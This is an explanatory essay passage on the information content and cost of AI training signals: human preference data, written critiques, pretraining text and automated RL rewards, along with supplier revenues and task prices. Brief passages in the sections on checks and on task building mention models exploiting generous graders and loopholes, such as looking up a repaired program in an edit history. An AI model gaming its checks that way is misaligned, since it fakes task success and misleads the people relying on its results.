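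More detail also does not always help. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) studied image generators and found that simple overall preferences produced better reward models than detailed ratings of separate qualities, and at lower cost. The study assumed that every extra quality costs as much to label as the first, which would be true if each label needed a fresh look. However, CH-Wang and colleagues found that extra labels are cheap once somebody has read the answer. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* also suggests that its reward models may have been too simple to use the detail.

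### Written criticism, corrections and demonstrations

A written comment can describe a fault that no checkbox covers. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comments from more than 7,000 people on 81,642 model answers. Each comment opens with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", and then explains it. The average comment is 438 characters long, which at about one bit per character gives a ceiling of about 438 bits. Typing it takes 44 seconds at professional speed. With 419 seconds of reading included, the ceiling is nearly 1 bit a second (438 bits over 463 seconds). That is at least about a thousand times the rate of an ordinary comparison and about a tenth of the rate at which a person can produce information.

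The researchers used the comments to train one model to criticise answers, and used human corrections to train another to revise them. Adding both models raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard, an automatically graded test of difficult requests, from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of a stronger model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0.

To find out whether the criticism itself mattered, the researchers trained a second reviser on the same corrections without the comments. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, below the 86.4 of a comparable reviser that saw criticism and slightly below the original answers. On a test with easy questions, the reviser without criticism scored higher, 67.4 against 64.4. Written criticism therefore seems to help mainly where an answer has a specific fault that is hard to find, but the evidence is fairly weak because the margins of error on Arena Hard overlap.

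Corrections were surprisingly hard to learn from. In about 30 per cent of cases, the revising model copied the original answer unchanged, even when the criticism pointed to clear faults. This is probably because human editors leave most of a text alone. A model trained to predict every token of the corrected version can do well by copying, and the few tokens that contain the correction have little influence. Further training with a reward for good edits stopped the copying. It was also hard to tell from a correction why it had been made, because editors in early batches often ignored the criticism and changed whatever they personally disliked.

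Demonstrations carry the most bits and take the most work. The professionals in *GDPval* needed an average of 404 minutes to produce a piece of work and 109 minutes to review one. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* gives a writing time of about 15 minutes for a short factual answer of about 65 words. That is about 325 bits in 900 seconds, or 0.36 bits a second (arithmetic), which is still far above the rate for any comparison of texts.

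Yet a model trained on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions was less factual and less complete than one trained on 1,000 of those answers plus marked errors in about 2,800 of its own answers. The second model's training data also took people less time to supply. A written answer contains many bits about names, dates and phrasing that the model either could have found in the source document or didn't need. A mark on a false sentence contains fewer bits, but they concern something the model gets wrong.

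### How large the human datasets are

Leading developers keep most of their preference data private, but the sizes of several datasets are public. *UltraFeedback* (2023) lists two early open datasets, OASST1 and QA-Feedback.

| Dataset | Year | Human judgements | Ceiling if only the order counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 ranked answers each | 19–76 kilobytes |
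| OASST1 | 2023 | 17,966 pairs | 2.2 kilobytes |
| QA-Feedback | 2023 | 17,118 pairs | 1.6 kilobytes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 pairs | 1.1 kilobytes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | 5.1 kilobytes |

The ceilings are calculated. QA-Feedback's ceiling is lower than its number of pairs suggests because workers compared four answers to each question. Four answers make six pairs, so the 17,118 pairs come from only 2,853 questions.

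According to Lambert, the HelpSteer series still contained the largest recent human preference datasets released for language models as of 2026. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. One person expressing 10 bits a second could give all of its final choices in just over an hour, but reading the material took far longer. At about 200 seconds per sample for each of three readers, the reading time works out to roughly 6,800 hours, or 3.4 working years, excluding time to think.

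The same readers also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, which is 50 to 250 bits at 5 bits a word. The comments in HelpSteer3, three for each answer, cover largely the same answers and total about 107 million characters. At 1 bit per character, that is about 13 megabytes, some 2,600 times the most the choices could hold. Much of it is repetitive, since three people often notice the same fault and all of them start with the same formula. Even if nine-tenths were redundant, the comments would still hold hundreds of times more information than the choices.

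## How much signal pretraining text and automated rewards supply

The largest public datasets of human feedback hold a few kilobytes of choices and some megabytes of comments. Pretraining datasets are far larger. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for V4-Pro, the larger of the two. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion for a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

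These totals count any repeated text each time a model trains on it. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), which describes a smaller model, reports 23.5 trillion "nominal" tokens, including two passes through the same trillion carefully cleaned tokens. A second pass brings less surprise than the first. Mass-produced pages that follow a template also add many tokens but little surprise, and DeepSeek filtered them out of its web data. The calculations below assume 30 trillion tokens of fresh text, a little less than DeepSeek's total.

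### Total surprise

With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the raw size of this text is 17 bits per token, or 510 trillion bits. To get the total surprise, we need to know how well a model predicts the text, and there is a published formula for that. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They then fitted this formula to the models' final losses (a model's loss is its average surprise per token):

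L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra surprise from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra surprise from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as the model and the data grow, leaving E, the surprise that would remain with an unlimited model trained on unlimited text. The formula uses natural logarithms, so its results are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

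For a model the size of V4-Pro, the formula gives an average of 2.6 to 2.8 bits per token over all of training. The range depends on the version of the fit and on how N is counted, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token. Across 30 trillion tokens, the total surprise is about 80 trillion bits, or 10 terabytes (arithmetic).

More than 90 per cent of this is E, the unpredictable detail that no amount of training removes. But E is an extrapolation, and its value depends on the text and on how software splits that text into tokens. A model that could see more context might predict some of the detail counted in E.

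### How much of it the model keeps

We can estimate how much the model retains by imagining that a sender transmits the whole corpus to a receiver with an identical untrained model. The sender encodes each token using the model's current predictions, which takes as many bits as the token's surprise. Both sides then train their copies on that token and move on to the next. By the end, the receiver has the text and a trained model. If the receiver had started with the trained model, the same text would have taken fewer bits to send. The difference is roughly the number of bits needed to send the model itself. This is the reasoning behind the quick estimate of epiplexity, which is the area under the training curve and above the final loss.

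Finzi and colleagues showed how to calculate this area from a scaling law like the one above. Only the data term changes during training. It is B/t^β after t tokens and B/D^β at the end. Adding up the difference between them over all D tokens gives:

retained information ≈ β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1 − β)

The 2022 fit has B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. With D = 3 × 10^13 tokens, the data term at the end of training is 0.0594 nats per token. Multiplying this by β/(1 − β), which is 0.398, and by D gives 7.1 × 10^11 nats (arithmetic). So the model retains roughly a trillion bits, or about 128 gigabytes, out of 80 trillion bits of surprise.

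That fit contained mistakes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β to 0.28 in the published text, which is enough to make the predictions inaccurate. Their fitting software had also stopped too early, as they later confirmed. With the corrected values, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658, the retained information falls to about 6 × 10^11 bits (arithmetic).

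| For 30 trillion tokens (calculated) | Bits per token | Total, in trillions of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw size | 17 | 510 |
| Total surprise during training | 2.6–2.8 | about 80 |
| The part that no training removes (E) | 2.4–2.6 | 73–79 |
| Retained, by the area method | 0.02–0.03 | 0.6–1.0 |

Doubling the text increases the retained information by only 55 to 64 per cent, depending on the fit, because later text mostly repeats patterns the model has already learned.

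Even the corrected figure is only a rough estimate. Thirty trillion tokens is 60 times as many as in the largest run used to fit the formula, and the standard error on B is more than half of B. The formula also describes the final losses of separate runs, so it only approximates the loss curve of a single run. Finzi and colleagues describe the area method as a heuristic. It subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference need not be an upper limit. In their experiments, the area was usually several times larger than the estimate from their stricter method.

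### Does a trillion bits fit in the weights?

Another way to check the estimate is to measure how much a model can store. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. The researchers gave each model more and more strings until the amount it had memorised stopped rising.

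The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 complete strings (calculated). Using 32 bits of precision per parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision wasn't used to store data.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used invented facts instead of random strings and found that models store about 2 bits per parameter. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as V4-Pro does, stored only about 1.3 times less per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

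On these figures, V4-Pro could store between 2.5 trillion bits (1.6 trillion parameters at 2 bits each, divided by 1.3) and 5.8 trillion bits (the same parameters at 3.6 bits each). That is more than enough for a trillion retained bits but far less than the 80 trillion bits of surprise, so the model can't have memorised most of its training text.

The same check fails for a small model. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The area method gives an estimate of 390 to 620 billion retained bits, but the model can hold only 29 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter. Its full weights file, at 16 bits per parameter, is only 128 billion bits, so the area must include information that the finished model does not contain. This is partly because N drops out of the area formula, so a small model gets the same estimate as a large one.

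So a trillion bits is best treated as a high estimate for the largest models. If the area is several times too large for them too, the true figure would be a few hundred billion bits. That is still thousands of times more than the roughly 13 megabytes of comments in HelpSteer3, though most of those bits are knowledge of language and the world.

### What a pass or a fail can teach

Automated rewards provide far less information per attempt. Suppose a question has one right answer and the model currently gives it with probability p. If training shows the model the answer, the model learns −log₂ p bits, which is just the surprise of that answer. If software only marks the model's own attempt as right or wrong, the mark carries on average at most the entropy of a coin with the same odds:

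H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of a right answer (p) | Bits from seeing the answer | Most bits from a pass/fail mark, on average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | about 92,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | about 82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row roughly describes an untrained model guessing the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. If training shows it the right token, it gets 16.6 bits. If software only marks each guess right or wrong, the model will fail about 100,000 times before it succeeds. It learns almost nothing from each failure, because failure was almost certain, and the 16.6 bits from the one success average out to very little per attempt.

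On average, seeing the right answer gives at least as much information as seeing the mark, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether an attempt was right. This holds even when p is above one half, where H(p) is larger than −log₂ p. The two formulas aren't directly comparable, because −log₂ p is the surprise of one particular answer and H(p) is an average over passes and failures.

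These formulas explain why reinforcement learning on automated rewards works much better after pretraining. Suppose each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. A model that started at 1 in 100,000 and learned only from marks would need three of these rises to reach 1 in 100, and each mark would carry less than a tenth of a bit throughout. Pretraining raises the pass rate through this range by showing the model answers. Developers can then choose problems that the model solves about half the time, where each mark carries nearly a full bit.

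### One mark after thousands of tokens

A model usually receives an automated reward only after a long attempt. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much this matters. It puts the signal from pretraining at a maximum of about 16 bits per token, falling to 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of training.

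For reinforcement learning, Ord considers how many tokens a model writes before it is graded. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. A pass or fail after more than 10,000 tokens gives less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a model writes around a million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which would lower the rate to less than 1 bit per million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

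With his figure of 3 bits per pretraining token, the ratio is 30,000 for attempts of 10,000 tokens and 3 million for attempts of a million tokens (arithmetic). But those 3 bits measure surprise, and almost all of it is noise that the model never learns. The area method gives only 0.02 to 0.03 retained bits per token, which lowers the ratio to a few hundred for the shorter attempts and 20,000 to 34,000 for the longer ones. These lower ratios could still be too high or too low, because the area method overstates how much the model retains from pretraining, and a model may also learn much less than 1 bit from a mark.

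Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens. He takes the model's capacity to be 3 × 10^13 bits, or 3 bits per training token, which assumes that each parameter can store 30 bits. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give a capacity of only 0.36 bits per training token, so this check doesn't support the claim that models learn most of what the text offers.

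He cautions that the ratio compares upper limits, and a model may fall short of either one. The information in a mark is also always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Beren Millidge goes further in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), arguing that a few relevant bits can be enough for a model that pretraining has already brought close to the goal.

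Ord's best guess is that the shortage of bits limits breadth more than depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, while reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers pick. He therefore expects fewer surprise abilities as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. His main example is game-playing programs. DeepMind's Atari agents became far better than people at single games, but learning one game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

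### How little storage reinforcement learning needs

If a training run delivers few bits, a model should need little new storage to hold what it learned. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on instead. The researchers compared add-ons of many sizes with ordinary training, which updates all the weights.

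When the models learned from written examples, the smaller add-ons ran out of capacity and did worse. But even the smallest add-on did as well as training the whole model when the training used automated rewards on mathematics problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, that add-on had about 3 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the model's 8 billion.

In one of these experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Each attempt supplied at most 1 bit, so the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits, or about 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a larger and better-known case, made 5.3 million attempts, which could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest add-on could store almost 11 million bits, enough to hold the signal from either run.

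This agrees with the bit count, but it doesn't prove that lack of information was the reason a small add-on was enough. The model may have already known most of the mathematics and only needed to use it more reliably. Llama 3.1 8B had certainly learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, because otherwise it would have had too few successes to learn from.

### A small experiment with random numbers

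*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, directly tests the difference between training on answers and training on marks. Very small networks had to memorise one random number between 1 and N. Some were shown the number, some guessed and learned only whether each guess was right, and some received a reward that rose as the guess got closer. The author describes 60 training runs, although nine conditions with ten repetitions each would make 90.

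The networks that saw the number learned it in two rounds at every size. Those that got pass/fail marks needed many more:

| N | Rounds when shown the number | Rounds with pass/fail marks | Observed ratio | Ratio from the formulas (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | 65 | 82 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | 300 | 431 |

The last column divides −log₂ p by H(p) for a first guess, with p = 1/N, and roughly matches the observed pattern. The post instead explains the results by comparing the 6.6 bits in a number between 1 and 100 with 1 bit per mark. That predicts a gap of only 6.6 times, but the observed gap was 65 times. A mark carries a full bit only when a pass and a fail are equally likely, and here passes were rare.

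Blind guessing finds the right number after N tries on average, and the networks needed more than that at all three sizes. The post still claims that they did slightly better than random search, because the number of rounds grew a little more slowly than N.

The reward for getting closer did worst, taking 7,004 rounds to work when N was 10 and still not working after 10,000 rounds when N was 100 or 500. The author thinks the networks learned to collect partial credit for near misses and then stopped improving. Ord suggests partial credit as one way to get more than 1 bit out of an attempt, but here a signal with more possible values taught the networks less. The training settings could also explain this, since the post doesn't report trying others.

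This is weak evidence about large models. The author tried the same comparison with a billion-parameter language model, but the model learned the task in only 3 of 120 runs, which the author blames on the setup. A random number is also the worst case for learning from marks, because a wrong guess of 37 gives no hint that 38 might be better. In mathematics, by contrast, a method that solves one problem often helps with the next.

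### Scarce in computing, cheap in people

Automated rewards supply few bits of signal per unit of computing, because a model may write thousands of tokens to earn one mark. They are still a rich source when human time is the scarce resource, because no person has to read those tokens. Human reviewers would have had to read R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts to judge them. With automated marking, a developer can double the number of marks by doubling its processors, without adding staff.

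At 1 bit per attempt, R1-Zero's marks could hold at most about 130 times as much information as the maximum for the 40,476 choices in HelpSteer3-Preference (arithmetic). Nobody had to be hired to make those extra judgements. Automated marks can therefore be plentiful even if learning from them is inefficient, and an argument that reinforcement learning wastes computing is little help in judging whether people can supply enough judgements.

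However, more computing does not provide more signal indefinitely. Suppose a model solves each of a developer's 10,000 problems half the time. One attempt at every problem yields up to 10,000 bits. Once the model solves each one 99 per cent of the time, another round yields only about 800 bits (10,000 × 0.081). The developer then needs harder problems, which somebody has to write or find.

Suppose the answer to each of those 10,000 problems is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each answer then carries about 10 bits, and the whole answer key carries about 100,000. If the model attempts each problem 32 times, software produces 320,000 marks, but the answer key and the model's attempts determine every one. However many attempts the model makes, the marks can't give it more than about 100,000 bits of information about the key. The model can still gain a great deal, since it may discover a method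 that works on problems nobody has answered. As with AlphaZero, that gain comes from computing, and people supply only the starting conditions.

The problems also carry information. Besides testing a method, a mathematics problem indicates which methods are worth having. If each problem took 100 words to state, at 5 bits a word, the 10,000 problems would contain about 5 million bits, many times more than their answers or the marks.

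### The human work in tasks and checks

Besides supplying the problems, answers and tests, people have to keep the difficulty suited to the model by replacing tasks as it improves. Thinking Machines used about 10,000 mathematics problems in one experiment and later used DeepMath-103K, a public set of about 103,000 problems. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, or about 333,000 in total, though some may have been repeats.

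Competition mathematics is an easy case, because books and websites already contain many problems with known answers. A task such as repairing a large program needs a working copy of the program and tests that accept every good repair and reject every bad one. Software can build some of this. *Kimi K2* describes a large system for generating practice data on tool use, and reports training the model in both real and synthetic environments. With such a system, people design the generator and inspect its output, so one person's work can yield many more tasks, but a mistake in the design can affect all of them.

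Mistakes in checks are harmful for the same reason. Millidge notes that attempts often fail for silly reasons, such as a wrongly called tool or a final answer without the required box around it. The resulting mark carries information about formatting but none about mathematics. A human reviewer might notice that the reasoning was sound, but software applies the same faulty rule to every attempt. If a check is too generous, training makes the model more likely to exploit the loophole. Someone has to read enough of the model's attempts to catch both kinds of mistake.

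Nobody knows how to write an automated check for some kinds of behaviour. Software can confirm that a refund was the right amount, but no simple test shows whether the model was patient with a worried customer. A developer who wants to reward patience has to start with somebody's judgement of what it looks like.

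## What human data costs

Developers have to pay for judgements, but they got most of their pretraining text for free because people had already put it on the internet. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to hire people to write the pretraining text for 64 language models released from 2016 to 2024.

### Paying for the pretraining text

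They kept their estimate low on purpose. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. Even at that rate, they found that paying people to write the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, well above the paper's headline range. The ratio rises when a developer uses more text or spends less on training.

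At the same rates, 30 trillion tokens would cost about $48 billion and take 6.25 million working years to write (arithmetic, assuming three words for every four tokens). The cost rises in proportion to the wage and falls in proportion to the writing speed:

| Assumption changed | Cost of 30 trillion tokens (calculated) |
|---|---|
| None: 30 words a minute, $3.85 an hour | $48 billion |
| 120 words a minute | $12 billion |
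| $50 an hour | $625 billion |
| The real cost per word of the Encyclopaedia Britannica | $18 trillion |

The last row comes from a check in the paper. Kandpal and Raffel's method values the encyclopaedia's 40 million words at $85,560, but the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, about 400 times as much. Most web text takes far less work than an encyclopaedia article, so the true cost is probably well below $18 trillion.

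A developer that had to pay for every word would buy fewer words. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. Buying a quarter of the text would cut the $48 billion cost to $12 billion, and leaving out spam and near-duplicates would cut it further.

The paper uses these figures to argue that developers should pay authors. For eight of the ten companies it examined, the text would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and for three, more than a full year's revenue. It also sets out the objection that a programmer who wins a promotion thanks to somebody's blog post doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise. Developers could train on this much text only because it already existed, whatever they owe for it.

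### The price of an hour, a judgement and a contract

Developers usually buy feedback from suppliers, companies that recruit and supervise the people who give it. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates from 2023 that put pay for this work at $1 to $50 an hour. The top of that range may be too low for the doctors and lawyers whom suppliers now recruit.

The developer also pays the supplier's share. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of specialists, passes 60 to 70 per cent of what it bills to its contractors, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. At two-thirds, an hour that pays the contractor $50 costs the developer $75. Together with the working times that CH-Wang and colleagues, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* and *GDPval* reported, this gives some rough prices:

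| What the developer buys | Time | Price if the worker gets $1 an hour | Price if the worker gets $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison of two long answers | 419 seconds | $0.17 | $8.73 |
| One written answer of about 65 words | 15 minutes | $0.38 | $18.75 |
| One piece of professional work | 404 minutes | $10.10 | $505 |

These are calculated prices, and the lower price for professional work is unrealistic because no professional would accept it. Actual price lists are hard to find. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls the collection of this data the most opaque part of modern post-training.

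A typical contract for several batches of human data costs about $500,000, according to the lecture. The customer and the supplier use the first batches to work out what they want, and the customer throws away much of that early work. At $8.73 per comparison, $500,000 buys about 57,000 comparisons, which can hold at most 57,000 bits, or about 7 kilobytes (arithmetic). Lambert says that suppliers can't meet all the demand and favour customers with big budgets and well-known names, and that few teams have the staff to make full use of what they buy.

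### How much developers spend

Suppliers' revenue gives a better idea of total spending. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article, relays these figures from a financial document seen by The Information. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and it expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

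Those yearly rates are one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so they are higher than what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year. They also include the contractors' pay, which Outlook Business puts at more than $4 million a day. At $50 an hour, $4 million would pay for 80,000 hours of work, or 40 working years, each day.

In November 2026 Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that more than five million experts in its network were "getting paid" to train models. But the summer's figure of $4 million a day comes to 80 cents each for five million people, so unless pay has risen enormously since then, most of them can't be working on any given day.

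Other suppliers are growing quickly too. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that Micro1's annual revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, and that the company keeps $150 million to $200 million of that $500 million. It also reports that Handshake's passed $1 billion earlier in 2026. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel AI's grew from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year.

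Figures for a single developer's spending are rarer. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on practice environments, the simulated software in which models attempt tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, compared that with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion in 2026 on computing for research and development. Although OpenAI is the larger company, they conclude that computing still costs far more than environments.

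### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang reached the opposite conclusion about 2024. They compared the combined estimated revenues of major data suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the combined computing costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The suppliers' total was about 3.1 times as large.

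The two totals cover different things. Suppliers' revenue includes work for any customer and any purpose, such as testing finished models. The computing total includes only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes. It leaves out experiments, failed runs and unreleased models.

That omission makes human data look much more expensive relative to computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget in 2024. The proportion was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published accounts before listing their shares. If OpenAI's proportion held across the industry, human data would have cost about 0.3 times as much as all research computing in 2024 (3.1 × 0.096), rather than the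 3.1 times obtained by counting only final runs. The same correction would cut Kandpal and Raffel's ratio for GPT-4 from 300 to about 30, which still supports their conclusion.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor, which had only just started, and don't expect that pace to continue.

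The paper also compares data and computing costs for two models whose developers published the amount of training data and the cost of computing. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning and about $500,000 of computing. At an assumed price of $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of computing. At the same price per sample, its data would have cost $60,000, or about 167 times as much as the computing.

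The $100 is a guess at what a person would charge to produce each sample from scratch. Zhu and Kang point out that even if the guess were ten times too high, the data would still cost more than the computing. But a developer can also select existing problems with known answers, or have another model write them, which could bring the price far below $10 per sample. Even the full $14 million would have been about a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing over a year, according to Denain and Wu.

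So human data may well cost more than the computing for a model's final, successful training run, especially when that run is short, but it doesn't appear to cost more than all the computing used in frontier research.

### From judging answers to building tasks

In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Mercor says that spending on human data shifted around 2024 from low-skilled crowd work to teams of software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who build tests and practice environments. Mercor sells this service, so it has an interest in promoting this account, but Snorkel's chief executive gave Reuters a similar description of his own business. Experts design the scenarios, tasks and scoring guides, and AI does much of the quality checking.

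A task for reinforcement learning has two parts, an instruction and a grader. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model works in a copy of Excel and has to make a table of revenue by region from raw sales data. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. For work without a single right answer, such as a legal memo, an expert can write a scoring guide in advance that says what a good answer must contain, and another model applies it to every attempt.

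Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers, and several agreed that a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A developer that wants to be a task's only buyer pays four or five times as much. The environment costs extra. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts a copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack, which would add $1,000 per task if spread over 300 tasks.

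Much of the price goes toward closing loopholes, such as an edit history where the model can look up the repaired version of a program. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Builders also have to make tasks the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70 per cent of the time.

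Good supervisors are harder to find than experts, according to the same interviews. A supervisor has to check that contractors aren't having a language model do the work, because the developer is paying for human judgement.

### One task, thousands of attempts

A comparison usually contributes one judgement, but a developer can use a task repeatedly. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculated how this reuse affects the balance between human work and computing. They assumed 64 attempts at each task in a training run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, so each attempt costs $7.50 and each task costs $480 per run. Using a task in five runs costs $2,400 in computing and produces 320 attempts.

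The price of the task itself shrinks with every attempt:

| Attempts at one task | Human cost per attempt, $200 task | Human cost per attempt, $2,000 task | Total computing at $7.50 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | $3.13 | $31.25 | $480 |
| 320 | $0.63 | $6.25 | $2,400 |
| 5,000 | $0.04 | $0.40 | $37,500 |

The table applies Erdil and colleagues' arithmetic to the prices that Barber and Denain collected. After 5,000 attempts, human work makes up only about 5 per cent of the total cost, even for the $2,000 task. But few tasks may stay useful for that many attempts, since the model eventually learns to pass them.

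Erdil and colleagues conclude that a developer spending $2,400 on computing for a task risks wasting all of it by saving money on the task itself. In August 2025, they predicted that leading developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it stands to gain from higher prices. The prices that Barber and Denain heard some months later were mostly lower than predicted, though the most expensive tasks cost much more.

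The result depends heavily on the cost of an attempt. The $15 was the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, which Erdil and colleagues use because xAI could have sold the same computing to customers. A developer with spare capacity gives up less. One estimate discussed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is 10 cents to $1 per attempt and 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. A reader replied that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. At 10 cents an attempt, 1,000 attempts at a $2,000 task would cost $100 in computing, far less than the human work.

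### A forecast of $100 billion a year

In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue forecasts that AI developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He estimates that they currently spend roughly $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers. He thinks data needs an effort on the scale of Stargate, a vast programme of data-centre construction.

He observes that models improve when developers increase model size and training data together. Computing has kept growing, but he estimates that only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text exist, and that hard problems for reinforcement learning are running short too. He concludes that developers will have to license private records or pay experts to produce new material. Because they need both computing and data, he expects them to spend a significant fraction of their computing budgets on this. He also thinks data becomes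 more valuable as models improve, because learning the last 1 per cent of a job can turn a model that helps a worker into one that automates the whole job.

Spending would have to grow about 94 per cent a year to go from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years. Some suppliers are growing faster than that. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $7 billion leaves out what developers spend on collecting data themselves, while the forecast includes licences, purchases of whole datasets and other collection costs. Much of the $100 billion could go to companies for records they own, which would buy no human feedback.

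It is also uncertain whether developers who need more data will spend proportionally more on it. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the amount of text, not to its price. Data could get cheaper if developers share it. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 sells some of the same datasets to several customers, at gross margins of 80 to 90 per cent, so a competitor would have room to charge much less.

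Two readers replied to DePue with other doubts. One argued that companies with valuable private data will refuse to sell it, because the buyer could turn it into a product their competitors can use. That reader would prefer models that learn on the job inside a customer's systems and send nothing back to the developer. The other suggested that models might need less data in future, since a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after one electric shock. Simulations, this reader added, could supply some of the data still needed. DePue acknowledges that better methods could reduce the need, but thinks progress on them is too slow and unpredictable to count on, and that no method can recover knowledge nobody has written down.

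### Dollars per bit

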